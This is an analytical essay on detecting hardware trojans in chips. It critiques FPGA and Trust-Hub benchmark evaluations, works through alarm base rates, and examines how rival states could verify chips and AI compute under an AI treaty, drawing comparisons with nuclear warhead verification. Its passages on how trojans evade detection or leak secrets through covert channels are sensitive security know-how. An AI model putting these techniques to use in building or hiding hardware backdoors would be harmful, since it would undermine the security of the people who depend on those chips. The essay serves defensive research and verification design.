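On an FPGA, researchers can measure a clean design, then load an infected one onto the same device and measure again. This is much cheaper than having two versions of a chip made, but it makes the detection method look better than it is. Both readings come from the same silicon, so process variation cancels, as in temporal self-referencing, and the difference between the readings contains only the trojan's contribution and noise.

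Comparing a device with itself can make a trojan much easier to detect. In the running example, clean chips vary by 2 mA and the trojan adds 0.1 mA, so a test that compares different chips catches it 5.5% of the time. Suppose the tester instead measures one device before and after loading the trojan, averaging 10,000 readings each time with an ammeter that has a random error of 1 mA in each reading. The error in the difference is then about 0.014 mA, and the trojan's added current is about seven times as large. A buyer can't do this with a finished chip, because nobody can remove the trojan from it.

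Fabricated chips can have the same problem if the researchers build in a switch for the trojan, as Ghimire and colleagues did.

When researchers reprogram a chip to add a trojan, the design software may also rearrange the rest of the circuit, and the test may then detect the new arrangement. Lecomte and colleagues found that merely rearranging an encryption circuit changed the pattern of voltage across the chip. A foundry adding a trojan to a finished layout would try to leave everything else where it was, so researchers should fix the original circuit in place before adding theirs.

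An FPGA study can avoid the first problem by comparing different devices, as Nguyen and colleagues did. But Helinski and colleagues could distinguish two production lots from the same factory, so if the clean and infected devices come from different lots, a program that seems to detect trojans might only be detecting the difference between lots.

### The Trust-Hub benchmarks

Most studies of design code and netlists use circuits from Trust-Hub. In *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits* (2017), Shakya, He and colleagues explain that they developed a set of infected circuits because researchers lacked standard test cases for comparing their techniques. The set includes encryption circuits, small processors and serial ports.

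*Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB* (Krieg, 2023) examined 83 of the 106 benchmarks it counted. Only three had a trojan that met all four of the paper's conditions: it works as documented, does harm that an attacker can deliberately activate, stays hidden while engineers design and check the circuit, and survives synthesis into gates.

One failure was an encryption circuit whose trigger should wait for four particular input blocks in a fixed order. The trigger worked when Krieg simulated the design code, but after synthesis it switched on as soon as the circuit left its reset state. The trojan also leaked the key through an extra output that the buyer would have had to connect. In many of the netlists, an automatic tool had attached the trigger to wires that no test can reach. Krieg used a solver to look for inputs that would activate such triggers, and in almost every case found none.

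How much these faults matter depends on the test. Krieg assumed an attacker who supplies design code to a company that will read it, and therefore counted extra files and inconsistent indentation as flaws that could expose the trojan. Neither matters to someone measuring a finished chip. A trojan that can never activate still has gates that leak current and slow signals, so it can be useful for testing a side-channel method. But a trojan that switches on immediately is easier to find than one that activates later.

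The criticism also affects Duque Antón and colleagues' perfect score. Most of their infected designs were Trust-Hub's AES circuits, and Krieg judged none of the AES trojans effective. The proofs are still valid because they apply to the design code, where triggers that fail after synthesis can still work. It is unclear, though, whether a capable attacker would write trojans like these.

For classifiers, the larger problem is that the data contain near-copies of the same circuits. Four of the five circuits that Xiao and colleagues used came in several infected versions, and 46,626 of the 46,628 clean gates in these versions had the same name as a gate in another version. Keeping all versions of the tested circuit out of the training data lowered the random forest's detection rate and raised its false alarm rate from 0.06% to 0.31%. A classifier can also learn coincidences in the collection.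 The 16 netlists contained 30 half-adders (small circuits that add two bits), all in one netlist and all part of a trojan, though removing this clue hardly changed the results.

*Trojan Playground* (2023) adds that the collection is too small to train machine-learning detectors and lacks the latest attacks. According to *The Seeker's Dilemma* (2024), the collection's users, unlike a real buyer, almost always know beforehand that a circuit is infected.

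### How often is an alarm right?

Even accurate detection and false alarm rates can be misleading if infected lots are rare. Suppose one lot in 1,000 is infected, and a test has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Of 100,000 lots, 100 are infected, and the test flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean lots. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are correct.

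The calculation is simpler with odds:

odds after an alarm = odds before × d / f

The odds that a lot is infected are 1 to 999 before the test, and an alarm multiplies them by 19, the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. Improving the detection rate barely helps, since only 2% of alarms would be correct even if the test caught every infected lot. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would make about half of all alarms correct.

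A pass is more reassuring. Of the 94,910 lots that pass, five are infected, or about one in 19,000.

Nobody knows how common infected lots are. Krieg wrote in 2023 that no real hardware trojan attack had been reported. If only one lot in 100,000 is infected, about 0.02% of alarms from the same test are correct.

The same arithmetic applies to gates within a design. Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026), in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*, report about 158 clean gates for every trojan gate in their Trust-Hub netlists. One well-known detector found 83% of the trojan gates in its original study, but Whitten and colleagues calculate from its published results that only about 5% of its alarms were right. When they rebuilt it and tested it on 11,392 gates, it found 51 of the 72 trojan gates and wrongly flagged 399 clean ones. Their own best classifier found 50 and wrongly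 flagged 54. Both results may be too favourable, because they split the gates at random between training and test data, so versions of one circuit could appear in both.

### What does a second test add?

The buyer can apply a second test to the 5,090 flagged lots. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, it flags about 90 of the 95 infected lots and 250 of the 4,995 clean ones. About 27% of the lots flagged by both tests are then infected, and adding a third such test raises that to about 87%. However, requiring all three tests to agree catches only 86% of the infected lots.

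Two tests that share a reference are not independent. Suppose one measures current, the other measures delay, and both take their clean values from the same simulation. In 4% of the clean lots, the manufacturing process has drifted so far from the simulation that both tests flag every lot. Each test also flags about 1% of the remaining clean lots at random, so its overall false alarm rate is still 5%. Both tests now flag about 4,000 of the same clean lots, instead of the 250 expected if they were independent. Even if they still catch 90 infected lots together, only about 2% of the lots flagged by both tests are infected, which is hardly more than for either test alone.

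A shared reference that is itself infected can make both tests miss the same trojan, so passing the second one adds no assurance.

Using different references for two tests helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the tests fail independently. Power use and electromagnetic emission both depend heavily on switching, so a trojan that rarely switches may escape both tests even if their references differ. A better pair is photographing a sample and measuring the current while a running chip repeats an operation. These methods have different sources of error, such as dust on the sample for the photographs and a forgotten timer for the current. Both methods still depend on a trusted design, so a trojan already in the design could escape both.

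### Opponents who know the test

These calculations treat the detection rate as a fixed property of the test, but an attacker who knows the test can choose a trojan that it detects poorly. Puschner and colleagues made their changes at random, and Dorschel and colleagues later found changes in the same cell libraries that the pictures could not reveal. Every detection rate also depends on a limit on what the attacker can do. Even Dorschel and colleagues allowed the attacker only to swap cells from one library, arguing that no practical defence works against an attacker who can do almost anything.

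Jin and Sullivan, in *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits* (2014), designed a trojan to escape power fingerprinting. It was large enough for earlier methods to find, but drew almost no power until it was activated. They simulated 200 clean and 200 infected chips, using total current and the current at eight separate points as the fingerprint. Even after principal component analysis, the chips with dormant trojans fell within the same region as the clean chips.

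They then had 18 clean and 18 infected chips made. While the trojans were dormant, the total current of the infected chips overlapped completely with that of the clean ones. When the researchers switched the trojans on, 16 of the 18 infected chips showed a measurable change. The trojan was thus much easier to see by comparing a chip with itself, as in the FPGA example. (The researchers controlled the trojan through a pin on the chip. A real one would need its own trigger, which would have to stay powered while it waited and might give the trojan away.)

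Jin and Sullivan therefore proposed monitoring the chip throughout its life. A sensor on the chip measures its total current nearly every clock cycle and raises an alarm if the current leaves a permitted range. The tester measures this range separately for each chip after manufacture and stores it elsewhere, so the foundry can't know it in advance. The monitor worked in simulation. But if a trojan is already active when the tester sets the range, the monitor treats its effect as normal, and two of the 18 real trojans caused no measurable change.

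Few evaluations let the opponent respond. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest that did. Four teams, with a total of 23 designers, modified the layouts of six cryptographic circuits to leave as little room as possible for extra gates. A red team of three then tried to insert 36 trojans of its own. The organisers avoided published trojans, partly because of Krieg's criticism and partly so that the defenders couldn't prepare for known examples.

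The contest tested ways to prevent insertion rather than detect it. It used an academic model of a 7-nanometre process, and nobody manufactured the chips. The red team fitted every trojan into every protected layout, but usually broke a timing or manufacturing rule. Against the three best teams, only 1 of its 108 best attempts broke no rules.

After the contest, the red team improved its techniques and tried again on the same layouts. Of the 108 attempts, 18 broke no rules. Nine of these were against the winning team, whose layouts had resisted all 36 trojans during the contest. The second result favours the attackers because the defenders could not respond, but stopping after the first round would have made the winning defence look far stronger than it was. Detection studies usually run only one round, with a fixed set of trojans that the researchers chose themselves.

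### What would a convincing trial look like?

Even a trial of a golden-free method needs a trusted record of which chips are infected. An independent organiser could have clean and infected versions of one design made on the same wafers, so that differences between lots don't reveal which chips are infected. The testers would then receive the chips unmarked. *The Seeker's Dilemma* proposes a similar trial for circuit designs, in which research groups around the world would prepare test sets, keep the answers secret and judge submissions. They would score submissions only once a month, so that nobody could tune a detector through repeated attempts.

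Some batches should contain no infected chips and others only infected ones, since mixed batches hide the weaknesses of population comparison. The testers should set their thresholds before seeing the chips and receive only the information a real buyer would have.

The red team should know the method and be able to test its trojans against it, revising them after each round. It should also be free to attack whatever the method uses as its reference, such as the process monitors used to calibrate a simulation. Its trojans should meet Krieg's four conditions as far as they apply to the attack.

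The number of chips needed for a test depends on the claim. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%, the testers would have to examine about 3,000 clean chips with no false alarms. To show with the same confidence that the detection rate for one trojan is above 95%, they would have to test 59 infected chips and detect every one. They would need another 59 for each further trojan, because the detection rate for one trojan is a poor guide to the rate for another. The published results should therefore list each trojan separately, as Xiao and colleagues recommend for families of circuits, and state whether the rates are for chips, cells or gates.

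None of the studies in the table meets all these conditions.

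## How could rival states agree on which reference is clean?

The methods described so far have to convince only one buyer, but an agreement between rival states on artificial intelligence (AI) would need a verdict that both sides accept. It might restrict how they train large AI models, and the chips in their data centres could report what they compute or block forbidden computations. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes one version, in which a small security chip called a guarantee processor supervises each AI chip from inside a tamper-resistant enclosure.

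The state that runs the data centre is the prover, the party showing that it complies, and its rival is the verifier. The verifier worries that a trojan in the data centre's chips will hide some of the prover's computing, while the prover worries that a trojan in the same chips will leak its secrets or let the verifier shut the data centre down. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, considers the case in which chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users all collude on a government's orders. Several of the security experts interviewed for the paper said that this differs from the threats they usually plan for.

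The two states can disagree about whether the design is clean, whether the manufactured chips match it, whether the chips picked for inspection fairly represent the rest, and whether the laboratory reported what it saw. Settling one of these disputes does not settle the others. For example, an honest laboratory can correctly report that a chip matches its design even if both contain the trojan, or if someone gave the laboratory the only clean chips in the batch.

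### Published designs as a common reference

Rival states can't simply use the designer's layout file as the reference, because the designer usually belongs to one side and the other has no reason to trust its file. Publishing the design at least lets both sides examine it. Aarne and Petrie suggest building on open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which publish designs for security modules.

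Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a subtle backdoor. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two published standards, the cipher DES and a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. The generator relied on fixed constants, and someone who had chosen them in a particular way could predict its output. The published standard didn't explain where the constants came from.

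Aarne and Petrie therefore expect very suspicious states to insist on designing the chip together from scratch, with engineers from each side justifying every choice to the other. They think this matters most for the enclosure, because engineers can check a chip's logic after the fact more easily than its physical defences. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that American and Soviet teams worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War. It also suggests paying outsiders who find flaws, since even two great powers might miss some.

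Even if both states accept the design code, an inspector needs a layout to compare with the chip. *ZTEE*, a post from the cryptocurrency research group Flashbots, explains why layouts are harder to publish than code. To turn code into a layout, a designer needs the foundry's process design kit, which contains the standard cells and reveals details of the manufacturing process. Foundries usually forbid designers to publish the kit or any layout made with it. According to the post, the most advanced process with an open kit was SkyWater's, at 130 nanometres. Making a chip at 130 nanometres instead of 28 can cost 20 times as much, and the 28-nanometre version can be 5 to 10 times better in speed or power use. OpenTitan publishes much of its design but keeps the layout closed so that it can use a better process.

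The two states would have to agree on one particular layout file as well as on the code. They can't rely on each compiling the published code and comparing the results. Baker and colleagues note that the design software may produce a different layout each time, and that running it on a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

### Opening finished chips

Baker and colleagues outline how a verifier could check hardware from a designer and a foundry that it distrusts:

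1. The designer discloses the design.
2. Inspectors draw a random sample of finished chips and photograph every layer.
3. They check that the photographed layout matches the disclosed one.
4. They work out the circuit from the layout and check that it matches the disclosed netlist, with no analogue additions such as the capacitor in the A2 trojan.
5. Engineers search the disclosed design itself for backdoors, using mathematical proofs where they can and teams of attackers where they can't.

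The third and fourth steps address whether the chip matches the design, and the fifth addresses whether the design is clean. Baker and colleagues call comparing a scanned layout with its design code "hardware design attestation" and list it among the problems that still need research.

One difficulty is the time it takes to photograph a chip. At the speed that Puschner and colleagues reached on their 28-nanometre chip, photographing 100 layers of a 100-square-millimetre chip one at a time would take about 42 years. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the work in parallel. Inspectors could expose a different layer in each of 100 copies of the chip and photograph all the copies at once, which would cut the time to five months. Splitting each layer among 50 electron beams would then cut it to about three days, though a chip with finer features would need slower scans. Inspectors could also examine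 several sampled chips at once, or photograph only the security module. If they photographed only the module, they would still have to confirm that it controls the rest of the chip and isn't a decoy.

Inspectors who photograph each of a chip's 100 layers in a different copy get a composite picture of 100 chips. This works if the foundry altered the masks, but it works poorly if only some chips are infected. If a trojan changes 10 of the 100 layers, inspectors can detect it in an infected chip only if they photograph one of those ten. They would therefore need about ten times as many chips to match the odds of photographing every layer of each chip.

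Harack and colleagues are much more doubtful about checking finished chips. They know of no way to image tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers without destroying the chip, and they think it's unclear whether even destructive imaging can recover the whole design of an advanced chip. They also say nobody can prove two chips are identical, so dozens of clean samples don't show that the chips still in use are clean. They accept that inspectors can reliably image much older and simpler chips.

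Harack and colleagues agree that random inspection can constrain an attacker who has to alter many chips, so the two reports differ less than they first appear to. The number of chips an attacker must alter depends on the attack. Aarne and Petrie expect that a state trying to evade limits on AI development would need many compromised devices, while stealing a powerful model may take only one.

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips. If the prover needs 5,000 infected chips to hide a training run, destructively imaging 59 randomly chosen chips gives the verifier a 95% chance of finding at least one, assuming that imaging reveals the trojan. If the verifier needs only one infected chip to steal the prover's model, the same sample has a 0.06% chance of including it. Random sampling can therefore reassure the verifier, but it gives the prover almost no assurance.

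### Supervising production

Harack and colleagues conclude that states can verify advanced chips only by cooperating in their production. Aarne and Petrie describe what this might involve for guarantee processors. Representatives of each bloc would be present at the factory, alongside security cameras. The manufacturing equipment might be unable to make any other design without an international official's approval. A party other than the manufacturer would test every processor, with processors assigned to testing facilities at random. Inspectors would thoroughly examine perhaps one finished device in 1,000 and photograph at least some of those in detail. Buyers would receive randomly assigned devices, so that nobody could direct an infected batch to a chosen customer.

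Sampling at that rate has a 63% chance of including at least one of 1,000 infected devices, but only a 1% chance if there are ten. (Aarne and Petrie give the right formula in a footnote but describe it as the chance of sampling none.) The supervision therefore has to catch smaller attacks. Ordinary factory practice helps somewhat. One of Baker and colleagues' interviewees, who had experience in hardware manufacturing, said that changing a chip's masks normally requires several people's approval and leaves a paper trail. Those safeguards are less useful if the government directing the attack also controls the people who approve changes. Supervision also comes too late for chips already in data centres.

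### Who has to give up secrets?

Both approaches require companies to reveal information they keep secret. Disclosing a design for inspection exposes the chip designer's work. Supervised production can also expose the foundry's methods, which are harder to learn from a finished chip. Harack and colleagues expect intense resistance from firms such as Nvidia and TSMC, and from their home governments, which would see the loss of these secrets as an economic and even a military risk.

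Baker and colleagues think disclosure may do less harm than it appears to, partly because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs. But a design that one rival has stolen can still lose value when every competitor receives it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, had earlier drawn encouragement from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Unlike a base's location, though, a chip layout can help a rival build better technology of its own. Baker's optimism also depended on someone developing inspection methods that protect secrets.

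*ZTEE* suggests that a foundry could show the layout and process design kit to a small committee, which would tell the public whether the layout follows from the published netlist and matches photographs of the chip. If the committee has to be unanimous, one honest and competent member can prevent it from passing an infected chip. Between rival states, the same rule would let either state's member block a clean chip to stall the agreement. *ZTEE* also has the foundry choose the members, so a treaty would need another way to appoint them.

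A computer could make the comparison instead and release only the answer. Baker and colleagues warn that this protects the secrets only if the computer is trustworthy, which raises the original problem again for a different machine. A cryptographic proof could show that the comparison was done correctly without revealing the layout, but it would take a lot of computation. The proof would also apply only to an image, so someone would still have to show that the image came from the chip.

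### Drawing a sample that both sides accept

*ZTEE*'s authors work on systems in which the operator of a chip has to convince many strangers that it is clean. An operator can't do this by buying spare chips and having them inspected, because the operator and the manufacturer may be colluding. A prover in a treaty has the same difficulty. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on the Flashbots forum, sketches a procedure:

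1. The manufacturer registers every chip in a batch on a public blockchain, a shared record that nobody can quietly edit.
2. It may also register some chips that it has altered on purpose. It publishes a commitment to the list of these chips, a code like the hashes in Myst that fixes the list without revealing it.
3. A public source of random numbers selects chips for destructive analysis. Whistleblowers can put down a deposit to nominate others.
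4. The laboratories publish their results, and the manufacturer then reveals which chips it had altered.
5. Another random draw assigns the remaining chips to buyers.

Registration has to come before the draw, because a manufacturer that knew which numbers would be drawn could assign them to clean chips. Two states that trust no outside source of random numbers can make their own with commitments. Suppose a batch has 10,000 chips, numbered 0 to 9,999. State A secretly picks 6,214, state B secretly picks 8,097, and each publishes a commitment to its number before either reveals it. The sum is 14,311, and its last four digits select chip 4,311. If either state picked at random, the other can't steer the result. A state that dislikes the outcome could refuse to reveal its number, so the agreement would have to treat refusal as a breach.

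A fair draw selects only a number, and someone could attach that number to a different chip. A working chip can prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it, but not after it has been taken apart. The notes leave this problem open and mention hardware watermarks as a possible solution. Both states could instead check the key immediately before opening the chip. This check fails if the manufacturer kept a copy of the key and loaded it into a clean duplicate, and *ZTEE* warns that manufacturers can keep copies if they generate the keys outside the chip.

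The deliberately altered chips test the laboratories. A laboratory that reports every chip as clean without inspecting them is caught when the manufacturer reveals which ones were altered. The planted chips also give some protection against dishonesty. Suppose a laboratory finds 21 altered chips, 20 of them planted, and wants to conceal the real one. If it can't tell them apart and hides one at random, it has a 95% chance of hiding a planted chip and being exposed. But a laboratory that takes orders from the state behind the trojan may know exactly what to hide. The manufacturer also has to agree to make infected chips, probably with a second set of masks, and according to the notes this could create new openings for attack.

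Some results would still be ambiguous. If a laboratory passes a chip that is on the list, either the laboratory missed the alteration or the manufacturer never made it. If a laboratory flags a chip that isn't on the list, either the chip contains a real trojan or the result is a false positive. The notes suggest doing the analysis in public, as some election officials do with recounts. Officials can recount the same ballots, but a chip can't be examined again once a laboratory has ground away its layers.

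### When two laboratories disagree

Suppose states A and B draw 20 chips from a large batch and each takes ten to its own laboratory. A reports that all ten of its chips are clean, but B reports that one of its ten contains a group of gates that isn't in the agreed layout.

Both may be telling the truth. If 5% of the batch is infected and neither laboratory makes errors, there is a 48% chance that only one will find a trojan. B may also have mistaken dust for a gate, made up the finding, or received a swapped chip.

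Chips held in reserve would help if both states had sealed them before the draw. A third laboratory could open some and look at the place where B saw the extra gates. If 5% of the chips were infected, opening 59 would again give a 95% chance of finding another example, which would support B. Finding none would not prove B wrong, because the attacker may have infected only a few chips.

The dispute is easier to settle if B reports the same extra gates in all ten of its chips. Luck can then no longer explain the disagreement, because even if half the batch were infected, the chance that B drew ten infected chips and A ten clean ones would be less than one in a million. If B is right, someone probably altered the masks, so testing a single reserve chip should show which side is wrong, if the third laboratory's equipment can detect the change. The test wouldn't show whether that side lied, made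 a mistake or received swapped chips.

Raw images can help with that question. If the extra gates are visible in A's photographs, A's software or staff overlooked them, or A concealed them. If B's photographs show a smudge, B made a mistake. But images are easy to fake. Vashistha and colleagues edited trojans into a photograph for their experiment, and a laboratory could do the same to frame a manufacturer. Publishing a commitment to each image as soon as the microscope records it would prevent later editing, but not an image that was false from the start. *ZTEE* raises the possibility of microscopes that sign their own pictures, though the states would then have to trust the chips inside the microscopes.

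A third laboratory is most useful if some of the disputed chip survives. An inspector should often be able to stop halfway and keep the rest as evidence, because photographing a layer leaves most of it in place. The loss comes when the operator removes that layer to reach the next one. The states could require each laboratory to stop as soon as it finds something suspicious. It would be safer to have both laboratories photograph every layer of every chip before anyone removes it, instead of dividing the sample between them. This doubles the microscope time, but lets both sides examine the same silicon.

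Flashbots' longer proposal avoids the problem by assuming an inspection method that leaves the chip intact. A second laboratory re-examines every flagged chip and a random selection of those that passed. One candidate for the inspection method is infrared imaging from the back of the chip. Silicon lets the light through but metal blocks it, so the image shows the gaps between transistors but not what each transistor does or how the wires connect. It could reveal only fairly large additions. A trigger activated by one particular 64-bit value needs more than 400 transistors, which Flashbots think might be enough to see.

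### How would states choose a golden warhead?

Nuclear arms control has a similar problem. A state that promises to dismantle a warhead might hand over a fake, and inspectors can't open it to check because its design is secret. In the template approach, they measure the radiation from a reference warhead and compare each later warhead with that record. In *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, a review of such systems, Yan and Glaser call authenticating the reference the "most fundamental challenge" of the approach. They propose choosing this "golden warhead" at random from the weapons that a state has declared as deployed on missiles or held in its arsenal.

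*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) describes how rival states could agree on a reference for checking nuclear warheads. Inspectors arrive unannounced at a missile base and, with their hosts, take a randomly selected weapon. Both sides accompany it, under tamper-proof seals, to a facility where they remove its plutonium core to serve as the reference. They send a neutron beam through the core and a filter whose composition only the host knows. They then replace the core with one from a warhead awaiting dismantlement, leave the filter in place, and repeat the measurement. Matching results suggest that the two cores are the same, and the secret filter prevents the inspectors from working out the design.

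The researchers tested the comparison on cylinders of molybdenum and tungsten that stood in for plutonium. It rejected cylinders with the wrong proportions of the two metals after about five minutes of measurement each. A box designed to look identical from the front passed at first but failed when turned 45 or 90 degrees. The procedure rotates both objects to a random angle so that the host can't prepare a fake for one view.

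*Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) reports that the American weapons plant Pantex has used an early version of template matching since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in their containers. Between rival states, template matching remains largely a proposal. US-Russian treaties have focused on missiles and bombers instead of individual warheads, and the last of them, New START, expired in February 2026.

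Inspectors can also do without a golden warhead by checking agreed attributes, such as whether an object contains more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. This resembles checking a chip against its specification and has a similar weakness, since an object can have every listed attribute without being a warhead. Yan and Glaser report that experts generally consider templates harder to cheat than attribute checks.

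### Why a deployed chip is a worse reference

A warhead chosen at random from a state's deployed missiles makes a credible reference, because a state that filled its missiles with fakes to deceive inspectors would disarm itself. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) argues that a warhead on a deployed missile is probably real because the country's nuclear deterrent depends on it.

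A chip's use in a working data centre shows that it works, not that it is clean. A verification chip with a trojan can still do everything its owner needs, and if the owner planted the trojan, it also does something extra. Use would be slightly stronger evidence if a state also relied on the chips to guard its own secrets, because it would then have a reason to keep out its rival's trojans, though not its own.

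Chips are also harder to compare. The neutron test compares the amount, type and arrangement of material in two cores, and a fake core would have to differ in one of these. A trojan of a few gates barely changes a chip's composition. The neutron test also leaves both cores intact, so inspectors who disagree about a result can measure them again.

Nuclear inspectors have run into the chip problem too. Their instruments collect secret data, so engineers add an information barrier, a device that shows the inspector only the permitted result. The host worries that hidden circuits in the barrier will leak the warhead's design, and the inspector worries that such circuits will falsify the result. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) write in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that current techniques can't rule out undeclared logic among millions of transistors,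 even in chips with features of around 50 nanometres.

Kowitt and colleagues therefore built a barrier with no digital chips, from about 500 separate parts such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or test on a bench. The raw signal passes through only 15 of them. In trials, the device counted neutrons well enough to distinguish highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still substitute a malicious part during manufacture or shipping. They expect states to negotiate over which parts to trust, as they would over the golden warhead.

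## Can treaty verification avoid needing a shared reference?

Kowitt and colleagues avoided having to trust digital chips by building an instrument without them. That won't work for an AI data centre, because checking its calculations takes a lot of computing. But rival states may not need to trust the same chips. Each could use its own and check the messages the other's chips send, so neither would have to know what a clean version of the other's chip looks like.

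*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system in which the only parts that both states must be able to inspect contain no digital logic. The most important is the optical splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one leaves through both. The others are one-way optical links, called data diodes, and the enclosures around the equipment. If an inspection would destroy a part, the states can swap in a spare and take the original to a laboratory.

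### Recording what the data centre did

The verifier monitors a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips, whose only connection to the outside world is a fibre. When a user sends a request to an AI model running on these chips, the recording works as follows:

1. The request enters and the answer leaves over the fibre. A network tap copies all the traffic to a simple device that belongs to the verifier.
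2. The device divides the traffic into pieces and calculates a hash of each. It doesn't interpret the contents, and nobody can reprogram it.
3. The device sends out only the hashes. It leaves out the time, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry hidden information.
4. A splitter gives the prover a copy of these hashes. The prover recalculates them from its own record of the traffic and checks that they match.
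5. The hashes pass through the prover's gateway, which converts the light into an electrical signal and back again and can change the timing. This removes any message hidden in the original light. A second splitter returns a copy to the verifier's device, which checks that the gateway hasn't altered the hashes.
6. The prover stores the traffic and lists what each group of hashes represents.

The hashes commit the prover to this traffic without revealing it.

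### Repeating a random sample of the work

The verifier then chooses some of the hashes at random and sends its choice through a data diode into a sealed room inside the data centre. The prover supplies the matching traffic, the AI model and the settings needed to repeat the calculation.

At least three computers in the room receive identical copies of the traffic. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each computer checks its copy against the hashes, repeats the calculation and looks for broken rules, such as the use of an unapproved model. A result leaves the room only if all the computers agree.

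The statistics for repeating recorded calculations are the same as for destroying chips, but repeating a calculation doesn't use up the record, so the verifier can run many more checks and the states can re-examine a disputed calculation. After 10,000 clean checks, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.03% of the recorded work breaks the rules. In a data centre that answers a billion requests a day, up to 300,000 of them could still be forbidden.

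The repeated calculation has to match the original exactly, which is difficult because computers round as they add, so the order of additions can change the result. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,010. Cankaya therefore wants the prover to record everything that affects the order of additions, including the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests the chips processed together. An emulator can then reproduce the same rounding on a different kind of chip.

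### What could a trojan do?

The effect of a trojan depends on who planted it.

| Chip | Trojan planted by the prover | Trojan planted by the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's hashing device | Sends hashes of harmless traffic to hide forbidden work | Sends secrets instead of hashes, but the prover's recalculation exposes the mismatch |
| Prover's gateway | Changes or drops hashes, but the returned copy exposes this | Lets hidden signals through |
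| Verifier's computer in the sealed room | Approves forbidden work, but the third party's computer disagrees | Tries to send out the AI model, but the other computers disagree |
| Prover's computer in the sealed room | Approves forbidden work, but the other computers disagree | Approves a leak, but the third party's computer disagrees |

The most dangerous case for the verifier is a prover's trojan in the hashing device. The prover could run permitted work on another machine and have the trojan hash that traffic instead of the real traffic. When the verifier asked for a sample, the prover would supply the permitted work, and every computer in the sealed room would correctly approve it. Cankaya would therefore prefer to build the device from several simple processors with different supply chains and compare their hashes.

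If the prover's gateway changes a hash, the verifier's device needs a way to report it, but the gateway controls the device's only route out. Cankaya suggests having the device sign summaries of the hashes so the verifier can detect changed or missing hashes. The signature scheme should allow only one valid signature for each message. Otherwise, a trojan could leak information through its choice of signature.

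A verifier's trojan in the sealed room can also leak information by deliberately giving a wrong answer, which stops the result from leaving. Cankaya counts this as one bit per fault and proposes a limit on how many faults the states tolerate, but the choice of which check to spoil also carries information. With 1,000 checks a day, spoiling one can convey about 10 bits. At one spoiled check a day, a one-terabyte AI model would take about two billion years to leak, but a 256-bit secret key would take 26 days.

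The computers in the room also need AI chips to repeat the work at a reasonable speed, and those chips are too complex for either state to trust. Cankaya proposes that a small trusted device send the inputs to an AI chip, withhold the prover's claimed answer, and compare that answer with the chip's output. The chip then can't simply return the claimed answer. However, the prover supplies the inputs and could try to hide the answer in them for its own trojan to read.

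Baker and colleagues suggest guarding against this kind of attack by having the prover convert its code to run on the verifier's hardware. Emulating the prover's chips is another option, but one of their interviewees estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the data, could eventually replace the sealed room. In one test that Cankaya cites, a single graphics processor took 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, three processors could produce more than 300 proofs a day. But nobody has yet reproduced the exact rounding inside a proof, and the verifier would still have to trust the device that made the hashes.

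### Can the states use shared or older chips instead?

Baker and colleagues also want to keep the verification equipment separate from the AI chips, but they propose that both states agree on an open design for the monitoring devices and let the prover inspect samples. Their proposal therefore still requires a shared reference, with the same disputes over designs and samples.

Baker and colleagues note that the verifier has simpler options for hardware it owns. It can buy from suppliers it trusts or compare the results of devices from several suppliers.

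Harack and colleagues point out that most monitoring devices don't need the newest manufacturing process. The states could make them together in an older factory, or use chips simple enough to inspect afterward. With a focused effort, such devices might be ready within several months. Harack and colleagues also say the states could install two or more untrusted devices that hash the same traffic, an idea close to Cankaya's.

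Older chips are slower, especially where recent progress has been fastest, as in AI chips and the links between them. Baker and colleagues estimate that traffic between AI servers is around 100 gigabytes per second per link. If an older chip could hash one gigabyte per second, the verifier would need 100 of them for each link or could check only 1% of the traffic.

A device also has to read the fibre and divide the traffic among the slower chips. Cankaya notes that turning such fast light signals into bits takes a sophisticated processor, and that securing that processor's supply chain takes years even if only one state has to trust it.

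Cankaya reduces the load by tapping only the connection for requests and answers, which carries much less traffic than the links between AI chips. This suits a model already in use. Training can involve a whole data centre exchanging data internally, so the verifier would have to treat the data centre as one group or tap the faster links as well.

### What still needs a reference?

Cankaya's design doesn't require a digital chip that both states trust, but each state still needs chips that it trusts itself. The draft counts a chip as untrusted unless the state relying on it made and assembled it domestically. By that rule, a state without its own foundry has no trusted chips. It would have to buy chips abroad and find a way to check them for trojans, which is the original golden reference problem.

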